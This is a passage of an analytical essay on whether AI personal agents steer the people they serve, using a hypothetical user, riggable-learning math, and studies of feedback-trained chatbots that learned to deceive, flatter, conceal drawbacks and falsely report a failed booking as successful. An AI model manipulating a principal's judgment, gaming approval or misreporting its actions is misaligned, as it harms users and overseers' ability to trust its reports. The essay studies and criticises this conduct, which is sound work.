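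The exact condition uses a mixture of the possible goals. Let H be a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and let P(R | H) be the probability it gives to reward function R after that history. The average reward function it has learned is then

e(H) = Σ P(R | H) R,

summed over the possible reward functions. Learning is *unriggable* if, for every partial history h, the sum over complete histories

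Σ P(H | h, π) e(H)

is the same for every policy π. In words, whatever the agent has seen so far, no plan it could adopt would change the average goal it expects to end up with. The child with disagreeing parents fails this test, since one plan leads to "banker" for certain and the other to "doctor". Mara's agent fails it too, because what it learns about her wishes depends on whether it guides her.

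Riggable learning can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But the penalty makes asking her the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as a simple program that moved around a small grid and lost 0.1 points per move. When the program already had the information that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting the money, and so earned 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 available for going straight there. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them. Until it asked, it counted each goal as half right, so taking the banker's money earned it 4.9 points by its own count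 but −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given it.

A personal agent could behave in both of these ways. It might hold a conversation whose outcome it already knows, because it needs Mara's "yes" on record. It might also avoid asking what she would miss about the workshop, because her answer could rule out a plan that currently scores well.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an agent can gain by manipulating its learning process even when the learning is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with the color it gets. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals without swapping the colors, so that it wants black to win when it plays white, and white to win when it plays black. Each goal has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap,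 because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

The same could happen with a thousand principals. Suppose half would have decided to move abroad and half to stay, and their agents reverse every decision. Half still move, so a company that checked only the totals would find nothing wrong.

Uninfluenceable learning would rule this out, but it is hard to achieve. One method defines the goal as what the person would have said if nobody had turned the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for personal agents, because the ability to correct an agent is one of its principal's main protections.

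### How hard Mara's agent would push

A short calculation shows when steering is worth the effort. As before, Mara's unsteered conclusion is b = 0.3, the agent's prediction is p = 0.8, and she ends at x = (1 − k)b + kp. Suppose that training penalizes the agent for the squared error of its prediction, and that influencing her takes effort, which costs ck². The agent's total loss is

(p − x)² + ck².

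Since p − x = (1 − k)(p − b), writing d for the agent's true error p − b turns this into (1 − k)²d² + ck². The loss is smallest when

k = d² / (d² + c).

With d = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the best k is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, which moves Mara to about 0.72. The agent's loss is then about 0.042, compared with 0.25 if it leaves her alone. It doesn't move her all the way to 0.8, because the extra effort would add more to the loss than the extra accuracy would remove.

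Under this formula, the agent also pushes harder the more wrong its prediction is. If it had predicted 0.4, an error of only 0.1, it would choose a k of about 0.17 and barely move Mara. In both cases the error measured against her final view is about 0.083, so someone who judged the two agents by that error would rate them as equally accurate, although one agent's prediction was five times further from her unsteered conclusion.

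All of this assumes that the agent can't revise p. If it can do so for free, its best policy is to let Mara think, lower its prediction to 0.3 and make no effort to influence her, which brings its loss to zero. (This removes the reason to steer, but not the influence an agent has without trying. An agent might also still gain by steering if people were easier to predict in some positions than in others, as with the biased coin.)

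Between these extremes, suppose the agent incurs a fixed penalty for changing its prediction. It will revise the prediction if the penalty is below 0.042 and steer Mara if it is above. The size of the penalty depends mostly on what the agent has already done. Suppose it gives away the duplicate tools, then promises the lathe to a buyer, then arranges the trial abroad, and having to undo each action adds 0.02 to the penalty. After the first two actions the penalty is 0.04, and the agent still does better to revise. After the third it is 0.06, and the agent does better to change Mara's mind.

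At that point, no matter how wrong its prediction was, the agent would not reconsider, because the loss from steering is cd²/(d² + c), which is always less than c, or 0.05 here. Acting early and irreversibly on a prediction therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to make the prediction come true.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

These models show what a good enough optimizer would do, but not whether training a real language model produces such behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to earn approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and supplied their ratings. The chatbot was well behaved at first but began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training.

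One of their four settings resembles Mara's case. The users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led many more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because they built in the rule that users who took the harmful action would be pleased.

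In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and only some users rewarded it for encouraging their bad habits. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. When the researchers had such a model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. An agent's caring explanations are therefore poor evidence that it isn't steering. These justifications don't show that the model believed them, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

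The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. In a third setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip in ways that are harder to filter out than false statements, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

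Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot clues about which users it could exploit. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a model that can't see what each user wants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50% and tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

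The model became more willing to side with all posters, whether or not they were at fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised the share of at-fault posters it told weren't in the wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points. Without validation-seekers, that share didn't change. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it sided with posters on weaker grounds.

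Asking for honesty hardly helped. The share of at-fault posters the model sided with rose by about 11 percentage points among those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 among those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it sided with nearly all the users seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and less often with the others. The chatbot in the 2024 experiment had done much the same.

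This is sycophancy rather than steering, since the model approved of what people had already done. It matters for personal agents because other users' reactions can determine how an agent treats a principal who wants something different. If Mara asked such an agent to be frank about whether she was making a mistake, her request would do little to protect her from sycophancy.

Both experiments depend on simulated users, and in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with them. They trained models on preferences that people had expressed two years earlier, then brought back 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, to talk with the models without knowing which was which. They also ran the whole experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order overall, but they were poor at predicting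 individual judgments, talked about different subjects and behaved differently over the course of a conversation. These weaknesses matter here because steering happens to individuals over many conversations.

The real participants did prefer the models trained on people's preferences, and these models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Adapting a model to each person's preferences improved it only slightly over training on everyone's preferences together. The experiment shows which traits people reward. But Kirk and colleagues trained on ratings they had already collected, so the models couldn't influence the people who gave them, and therefore couldn't have learned to shift users' preferences.

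Teams that run chat products have had similar trouble. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that thumbs-up data were unsuitable for direct training, partly because they rewarded flattery.

Training on feedback can also move a model toward its users, rather than users toward the model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. After training, the two models in a pair gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. On average, each model had moved toward its own audience.

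In terms of the calculation for Mara, these models revised only p. They could not change b, because the simulated feedback came from fixed survey answers. A personal agent can change either, and training will favor whichever is easier to change.

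## Why endorsement afterwards can stop being evidence

A year after the move, Mara tells her agent that she is glad she went. The agent helped form the outlook from which she now judges the move, so she might have said the same thing even if selling the workshop had been a mistake. This weakens her endorsement as evidence that the agent served her, even though she has lived with the decision and knows things about the job and the city that nobody could have told her beforehand.

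A principal's later approval is weaker evidence that an agent served her well the more likely she was to approve even if it had served her badly. This assumes that serving someone and winning their approval are separate facts, so that a person can be content with a bad outcome or resent good help. Most accounts of a person's good allow this. On Railton's account, for example, water would be good for Lonnie, who is dehydrated, even if he complained about it. Someone who thinks that being served well simply means approving later will reject this assumption, and the rest of the argument with it.

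### Mara's approval in numbers

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a smoke alarm is nine times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't, hearing it multiplies the odds of a fire by nine. If the alarm is equally likely to sound either way, the ratio is 1 and hearing it is no evidence of a fire.

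Suppose an observer who has heard nothing from Mara yet puts the chance that the agent served her at 60%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Once Mara endorses the decision, the new odds are

1.5 × P(endorses | served) / P(endorses | not served).

If the agent stayed out of Mara's reflection, she would endorse the outcome 90% of the time if the agent had served her and 30% of the time if it hadn't, since people come to accept some bad outcomes on their own. Her endorsement would therefore triple the odds that the agent had served her, from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises the probability to about 82%.

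If the agent steered her, she would endorse the outcome 95% of the time if it had served her and 90% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio of these two rates is now only about 1.06, so her endorsement raises the odds that the outcome served her to 1.58, a chance of about 61%.

The table gives the same figures for 1,000 people in Mara's position, of whom their agents served 600.

| | Endorse (served / not served) | Share served among those who endorse | Regret (served / not served) | Share served among those who regret |
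|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 540 / 120 | 82% | 60 / 280 | 18% |
| With steering | 570 / 360 | 61% | 30 / 40 | 43% |

Steering raises the number of people who approve from 660 to 930, although the agents serve no more people well. A company that compared the two kinds of agent by customer satisfaction would choose the ones that steer.

The argument depends on the 90% chance that a steered Mara would endorse a bad outcome. That chance is high because the same six weeks of conversation produced both her decision and the standard by which she judges it. If selling had been a mistake, an unsteered Mara might notice that she misses working with her hands and conclude that she chose wrongly. The steered Mara has learned to treat that feeling as grief that will ease with time. She also can't regret missing out on the neighbor's rent, because she still doesn't know about it.

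If steering were less thorough, her endorsement would be stronger evidence. If steering had raised the figure from 30% to only 60%, her endorsement would still increase the chance that the agent served her to about 70%.

Regret is still evidence against the agent. After steering, Mara would express regret 5% of the time if the agent had served her and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so her regret lowers the chance that it served her from 60% to about 43%. Her endorsement would raise that chance by only about one percentage point. An agent that logs approval as success and attributes regret to a bad mood is discarding the most informative entries in its log.

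Asking Mara again doesn't help much. Even if her answers were independent, it would take about twenty steered endorsements to provide as much evidence as one unsteered endorsement. Her answers aren't independent, because the same conversations shaped them all.

An observer who doesn't know whether the agent steered the principal might put the chance at 50%, whether or not the agent served her. Her endorsement then raises the chance that the agent served her to about 70%. It also raises the chance that the agent steered her to about 58%, because steered people endorse more often.

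None of this shows that the agent served Mara badly. The observer thought it probably served her before she spoke, and has little reason to think differently afterwards. (The example also keeps the starting figure at 60% in both cases, although steering might itself make good service more or less likely.)

### Influence that makes approval better evidence

Influence on Mara's judgment doesn't always spoil her approval as evidence. Suppose that after the move a different agent explains benefits she had overlooked, and its explanations convince her only when the benefits are real. She might then endorse a good outcome 98% of the time and a bad one still only 30% of the time. Her endorsement would raise the chance that the agent served her to about 83%, slightly more than if it had said nothing.

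Suppose this agent also tells her when a decision has turned out badly, so that she endorses bad outcomes only 10% of the time. The ratio rises to 9.8, and her endorsement now raises the chance to about 94%. This agent has influenced her judgment a great deal, and her endorsement is much better evidence as a result.

Lonnie's case works the same way. If a helper brings him water when he wants milk, he may be annoyed until the helper explains that he is dehydrated. He then approves, but the same explanation would have been unlikely to persuade him if he had been well hydrated, because he would have drunk the water and felt no better.

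Approval can also be worthless as evidence when nobody has influenced it. If Mara dislikes conflict so much that she tells everyone who helps her that they did well, her endorsement has a ratio of 1 before the agent says anything. Her endorsement is evidence only if she would have answered differently had the agent served her badly.

### When to trust one's later judgment

In the first week, Mara might also reason that she should already believe leaving was right, because in a year she will probably be convinced that it was.

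In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that supports this kind of reasoning, known as the *reflection principle*. For any claim A and any degree of confidence r,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Supposing you will later be 80% sure of something, you should be 80% sure of it now. If you know that tomorrow's X-ray will convince you that your wrist is broken, you may as well believe it today. Van Fraassen argued that someone who breaks this rule can be led to accept bets, some now and some later, that together lose money whatever happens.

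The rule has clear exceptions. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it, and knows what it does, should not conclude that they will be able to fly in an hour. Christensen also answered the argument from bets. A bookmaker could make a sure profit from a married couple who disagree by betting with each of them, but that doesn't make either of them irrational. The same may be true of a person's present and future selves.

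Forgetting is another exception. William Talbott's *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology* (1991) gives the example of a person who had spaghetti for dinner tonight. In a year, they will probably not remember it and will think it fairly unlikely that they had spaghetti on this date, but that is no reason for them to doubt it tonight. Rachael Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) offers a qualified version of the principle for people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will revise their beliefs correctly in response.

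Mara only seems to qualify. The agent gives her no drug, she forgets nothing important, and everything it tells her is true, but she makes a mistake in how she revises her beliefs. She treats the leaking roof and the happy former colleague as a fair sample of the relevant facts, when the agent selected them with its forecast in mind. If she allowed for that selection, she could trust her later judgment more.

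The reflection principle also covers only beliefs. Part of what changes in Mara is how much she cares about the workshop, and people can come to care about different things without mishandling evidence. The principle therefore can't be used to decide whether to defer to a later self who wants different things.

### True examples and false confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out what happens to a person who makes Mara's mistake about selection. This person applies the rules of probability correctly but wrongly assumes that the AI's examples come from the world at large.

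The person has some initial data, d₀, and tells the AI their best guess, h*. An unbiased AI would ignore the guess and draw its next example from reality, and with enough such examples the person would approach the truth. A sycophantic AI draws an example, d₁, that would be typical if h* were true. The person updates on it as if it were independent evidence. Averaging over the guesses people might start with and the examples they might get,

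E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

for every hypothesis h. On average, people who talk with this AI get no closer to the truth. But each of them keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess, so each becomes surer of it.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two. One version of the chatbot offered examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12. These also satisfied the real rule, so the chatbot showed participants nothing false.

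Of the participants who got examples chosen to fit their guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random sequences of even numbers. An ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose did no better, at 5.9%, and raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable. Examples chosen to contradict the participant's guess led 14.1% to the rule, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% for examples that fit the guess.

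Unlike the game, Mara's decision may not have a right answer that researchers could check. But the study shows that an adviser can make people more confident without making them right more often, even if it never says anything false. Mara's confidence that she chose well could have come about the same way.

### Ratings of agreeable and accurate assistants

Several experiments measured both people's confidence and their approval of the adviser. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, comparing replies that affirmed what a person had done in a conflict with replies that disapproved of it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a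 conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

The affirming replies made people surer that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale after the live chat and by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined dilemmas. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right. Yet they rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to return to it.

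If the disapproving replies served these people better, their approval had a likelihood ratio slightly below 1, so it counted slightly against the adviser. That assumption is reasonable for the imagined dilemmas, where the Reddit forum's verdict provides a rough outside standard. It is less secure for the real conflicts, because only the participants knew what had happened. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the differences could come partly from people disliking disapproval.

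Mara can discount her brother's advice because she knows it comes from him, but knowing that advice comes from an AI may not reduce its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Many participants described the affirming AI as objective or fair.

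Approval may also fail to reflect very large differences in reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user at almost any cost. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time. The figure was 60% for the version with no special instructions, 45% for a mildly sycophantic version and 9% for a strongly sycophantic one.

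Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Ratings of those three did not differ significantly, even though one was right under pressure almost seven times as often as another. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its independence.

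These studies are about sycophancy rather than steering. But once Mara began to lean toward leaving, her agent was confirming a view it had helped create.

A small study of personal agents, Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, comes closer to her case. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and could refine the description where the answers differed. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

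When Fell separately asked the participants and their agents a new set of questions, the answers matched well for some people and hardly at all for others. The agents resembled one another more than the participants did, and they never took a neutral position, although some participants did. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only one agent.

Some participants had also moved toward their agent's answer during the interviews. One wanted people on a discounted energy tariff to have to use power at off-peak times, partly so that they wouldn't sit and watch television all day. The agent stressed in its answer how hard this would be for some households. The participant agreed that it would be a lot harder and said the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have found a more considered version of the participant's view or replaced that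 view with a more presentable one. The participant's satisfaction doesn't show which of these happened. The study had only twelve participants, too few to show how common such cases are.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of users' approval, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call disempowerment in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their own values.

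A transcript rarely shows what a person's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI could distort a user's picture of reality by confirming their belief in a plot against them, their value judgments by calling their partner "toxic" and telling them to leave, or their actions by writing a personal message for them to send unchanged.

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant ones, such as technical work, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. Anthropic estimates that severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential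 was much more common in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

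The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Approval was again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average where they seemed to have made value judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their values. Some of the latter group had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me".

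This pattern looks like what we would expect from the likelihood-ratio argument. A person whose message ends a relationship soon finds out that something went wrong, while a person with a new false belief uses that belief to judge the conversation that produced it. Mara is more like the second person, since she can't learn from her new life what keeping the workshop would have been like.

But some of the pattern comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They recognized distorted actions and value judgments partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will tend to give a thumbs down. The false beliefs may have the opposite bias, because users showed that they had adopted a belief with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who say that will tend to give a thumbs up. Users who came to regret an action but never returned to say so would not appear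 among the regretful cases.

The comparison also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the judgment to them. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Many of these users may also have received advice that suited them well, so their high ratings of conversations with the potential to distort don't show that they approved of actual distortion.

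Most of the users in these conversations had asked the AI to tell them who was right, what to do or what to write, and they seldom objected to its answer. Mara had not asked her agent to decide anything, but it guided her anyway. The study therefore gives better evidence about what people approve of than about how often an AI steers them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a *preference model* would discourage disempowering replies. Developers train such a model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use it to score a chatbot's replies during training. One Claude model wrote 3,600 prompts that might draw out disempowering replies. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to do so and collected 32 replies to each from another Claude model. They then used a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best reply from larger and larger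 sets. If the preference model had scored disempowering replies lower, they would have become rarer among the selected replies as the sets grew.

Their share stayed roughly the same. Unlike the users who gave thumbs up, the preference model did not strongly favor these replies, but it didn't screen them out either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. Even so, an agent's developers could not rely on such a score to detect when its help had displaced the user's own judgment.

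### Defending a choice one did not make

A defender of Mara's approval might point out that she can explain in detail why leaving was right for her, and argue that a person who gives good reasons for a choice presumably made it for those reasons.

Research on *choice blindness* casts doubt on using endorsement afterwards as evidence. In the first experiment, in 2005, researchers showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected.

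The effect extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

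People with opinions accepted reversals too. The reversals that participants accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing.

An accepted reversal can also last. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that people later remembered 68% of the swapped answers they had accepted as the swapped version, while they misremembered 19% of unaltered answers.

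Grassi and colleagues dispute that people are blind to the swaps. They ran a version in which 41 participants chose between color photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which trials had been false, participants identified 84%. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Many had said nothing because they assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

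In a second experiment, with black-and-white photographs of faces, participants identified only 43% of the swaps afterwards. How well people notice swaps therefore depends heavily on the material. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) also found signs of hidden knowledge. Participants in Argentina were less confident about swapped political answers even when they hadn't noticed the swap, and the swaps didn't change how they intended to vote.

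This criticism weakens the claim that people don't know their own minds, but it doesn't make their explanations much better evidence. Ten participants in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment never mentioned a swap, although they could later identify most of the swaps. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. Mara might likewise half remember that she once leaned toward keeping the workshop, and still fluently explain to her agent why she had always needed to leave.

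## The view that later endorsement settles the matter

In the likelihood-ratio argument, Mara's approval is evidence about a separate fact, whether the agent served her. Someone could reply that there is no separate fact. Mara has to live with the decision, and if she is glad of it and stays glad, the agent served her. A more modest reply is that she could be wrong, but nobody else is in a position to overrule her. On either version, her answer a year later is final.

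### Why the later self seems the better judge

In the first week, Mara could only imagine the job abroad. A year later, she knows from experience what the work is like and how often she thinks about the workshop. People routinely try to predict this kind of hindsight when making a decision. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between going to the movies and working on a paper for the evening. She realizes that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and takes this as a good reason to work.

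Parents rely on the same reasoning when they make a reluctant child take piano lessons. The grown child may be grateful partly because the lessons taught her to enjoy music, and few people would dismiss her gratitude for that reason. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin called parental authority a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects this idea as a sufficient justification but sees considerable merit in it. The idea makes parents answer to what the child will actually think instead of to a theory of the good life, which helps when reasonable people disagree, for instance about home schooling. Parents can also learn from others what their child may come to value, even if they have never had the experience themselves.

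Therapy often changes the outlook from which a client later judges it, and deferring to the client's earlier outlook can harm the client. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user Charlie's initial wishes and keeps optimizing for them. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

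Dismissing someone's later endorsement can also seem disrespectful. Harman describes deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. Some take offense at the claim that a cure would have been better, because it seems to imply that they are mistaken to value their lives as they are. Mara could take similar offense if a stranger told her that her contentment didn't count, because the stranger would be overruling her in favor of a hypothetical woman who stood at 0.3.

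### Consent after the fact

Rosemary Carter gave later approval a formal role in ethics. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with a person mainly for the sake of that person's welfare. Such an act appears to violate the person's right to be left alone, but Carter argued that it is justified if and only if it meets a condition based on the person's actual consent.

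The consent may come before the interference or after it. Van De Veer (1979), replying to her in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition that after the interference, the person must either consent explicitly or be disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. John Stuart Mill's example fits this well. An official who has no time to explain seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. The man may be furious, but he will presumably consent once he learns that the bridge is unsafe.

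Carter made later consent central to her account, but she did not think it settled the matter regardless of how it came about. She restricted when consent produced by the interference itself could count, and Van De Veer connects one of these restrictions with a case of brainwashing. Without some such restriction, people could justify coercing someone by also altering the victim's mind.

Critics also doubted that consent can work backward. If someone has a right until she gives it up, giving it up on Friday seems too late to permit what happened on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that a person can do this before or after the act.

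A person can be glad that an act happened and still object to it. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of the prank and still demand payment for the bag. Howard describes a parent who gambles a child's college savings on slot machines and quadruples them. The child may be happy with the money without thinking that the gamble was justified.

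Mara told her agent that she was glad and that it knew her better than she knew herself. She was talking about the outcome and the agent's insight. She did not say that she didn't mind how it had run those six weeks, and she could hardly have said so, because she doesn't know that it kept quiet about the neighbor. On Chwang's account, she has not yet consented to the steering. (Carter's account would need stretching to cover the case in any event, since the agent influenced Mara mostly without coercing her.)

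### "Would endorse" and "did endorse"

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies the idea of endorsement to reliance on Claude, not to influence in general, and does not claim that a user's later approval is final. Anthropic writes, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said that they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

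A person may endorse something that she would not endorse on reflection, for example if she said yes hastily or on bad information. It can also be true that she would endorse something she has never thought about. Mara did endorse her agent's help, but whether she would endorse it on reflection depends on what kind of reflection is meant. If the agent may guide her reflection, it can make it true that she would endorse its help by the same means that it used to get her actual approval.

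Anthropic also wants AI systems to help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse", which applies the standard to the process of reflection as well as its result. Mara might well reject a process in which her adviser chose the facts to fit a forecast. But an agent could get her to approve of that too, perhaps by convincing her that she needs a push.

By the same document's rule of thumb, it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. For a personal agent, the result depends heavily on which version of the person it considers. In the first week, Mara would probably have been upset to learn about the neighbor, but a year later, settled abroad, she might laugh about it. An agent that relies on its forecast of her later reaction will see no warning sign.

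### Two versions of Alice

Carroll and colleagues tell Alice's story in two stages. In the first, the assistant does nothing to influence her. She tells it to refuse any requests for unhealthy food, and some time later she asks it to order fast food. A defender of later endorsement can sensibly answer that Alice is an adult who has changed her mind, so the assistant should order the food, perhaps after reminding her of what she said before.

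In the second stage, the assistant has soothed away Alice's worries about her health, and she endorses its influence. If endorsement is all that counts, this assistant has done at least as well as one that simply obeyed her. But Alice might have called that influence manipulation when she made her first request.

The general objection is that the view permits any influence strong enough to secure its own approval. In a case from John Rawls that Howard discusses, a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient abandon a philosophical belief and later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. He can defend the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but she will be glad only because he treated her.

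Howard thinks that Rawls dismissed such approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our upbringing and our friends, and the patient may by now have good reasons of her own for valuing the change. This is a fair defense of approval that someone else helped to cause, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand whether to interfere. On one reading that Chwang considers, a reasonable expectation of later consent justifies acting in advance. A friend usually has that expectation because she knows the other person well, but an agent could have it merely because it is persuasive. The more power the agent had over its principal's opinions, the more it could then do without asking. Chwang would exclude the clearest abuses, since he thinks that brainwashing makes consent worthless whether it comes before or after. Training on final reward gives an agent the same license,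 because it scores the agent's actions by the values its principal ends up with.

### If only stable, informed endorsement counts

Defenders can answer that only stable, informed endorsement, not passing contentment, settles whether an agent served someone. This answer handles many bad cases. Alice had health problems when she first asked for help, so a defender can say that she is content only because she has lost sight of them. A doctor could show her the test results and see whether she remains content.

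She might still order the burger after reading and understanding the results, because the assistant may have changed how much she cares about her health rather than what she believes about it. She would be accepting a known risk, as a climber does, and a doctor could tell her nothing new about it.

Stability protects even less against an agent that stays with its principal for years. Suppose Mara and her agent talk once a month and it keeps its forecast of 0.8. Each talk moves her halfway from her current position to the forecast, and between talks a tenth of her shift away from 0.3 wears off. Before long, her wish to leave cycles between about 0.71 before each talk and 0.75 after it. If asked every year for a decade, she would give the same answer, but only because the agent keeps renewing her opinion. If the talks stopped, she would drift back and be evenly torn again after about eight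 months.

The defender could therefore require that the endorsement last without the agent. That test would expose this arrangement, at least if someone paused the talks before Mara sold the workshop. It would not expose influence that never wears off, or contentment that now depends on a new job and new friends.

Howard repeats a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling that tests the reply further. An old clown of the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The old man knew what his father had done and still approved of it at the end of a long career, when nobody was working to keep him content. His endorsement was about as stable and informed as a real person's can be, but hardly anyone would conclude that his father had been right to break his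 legs.

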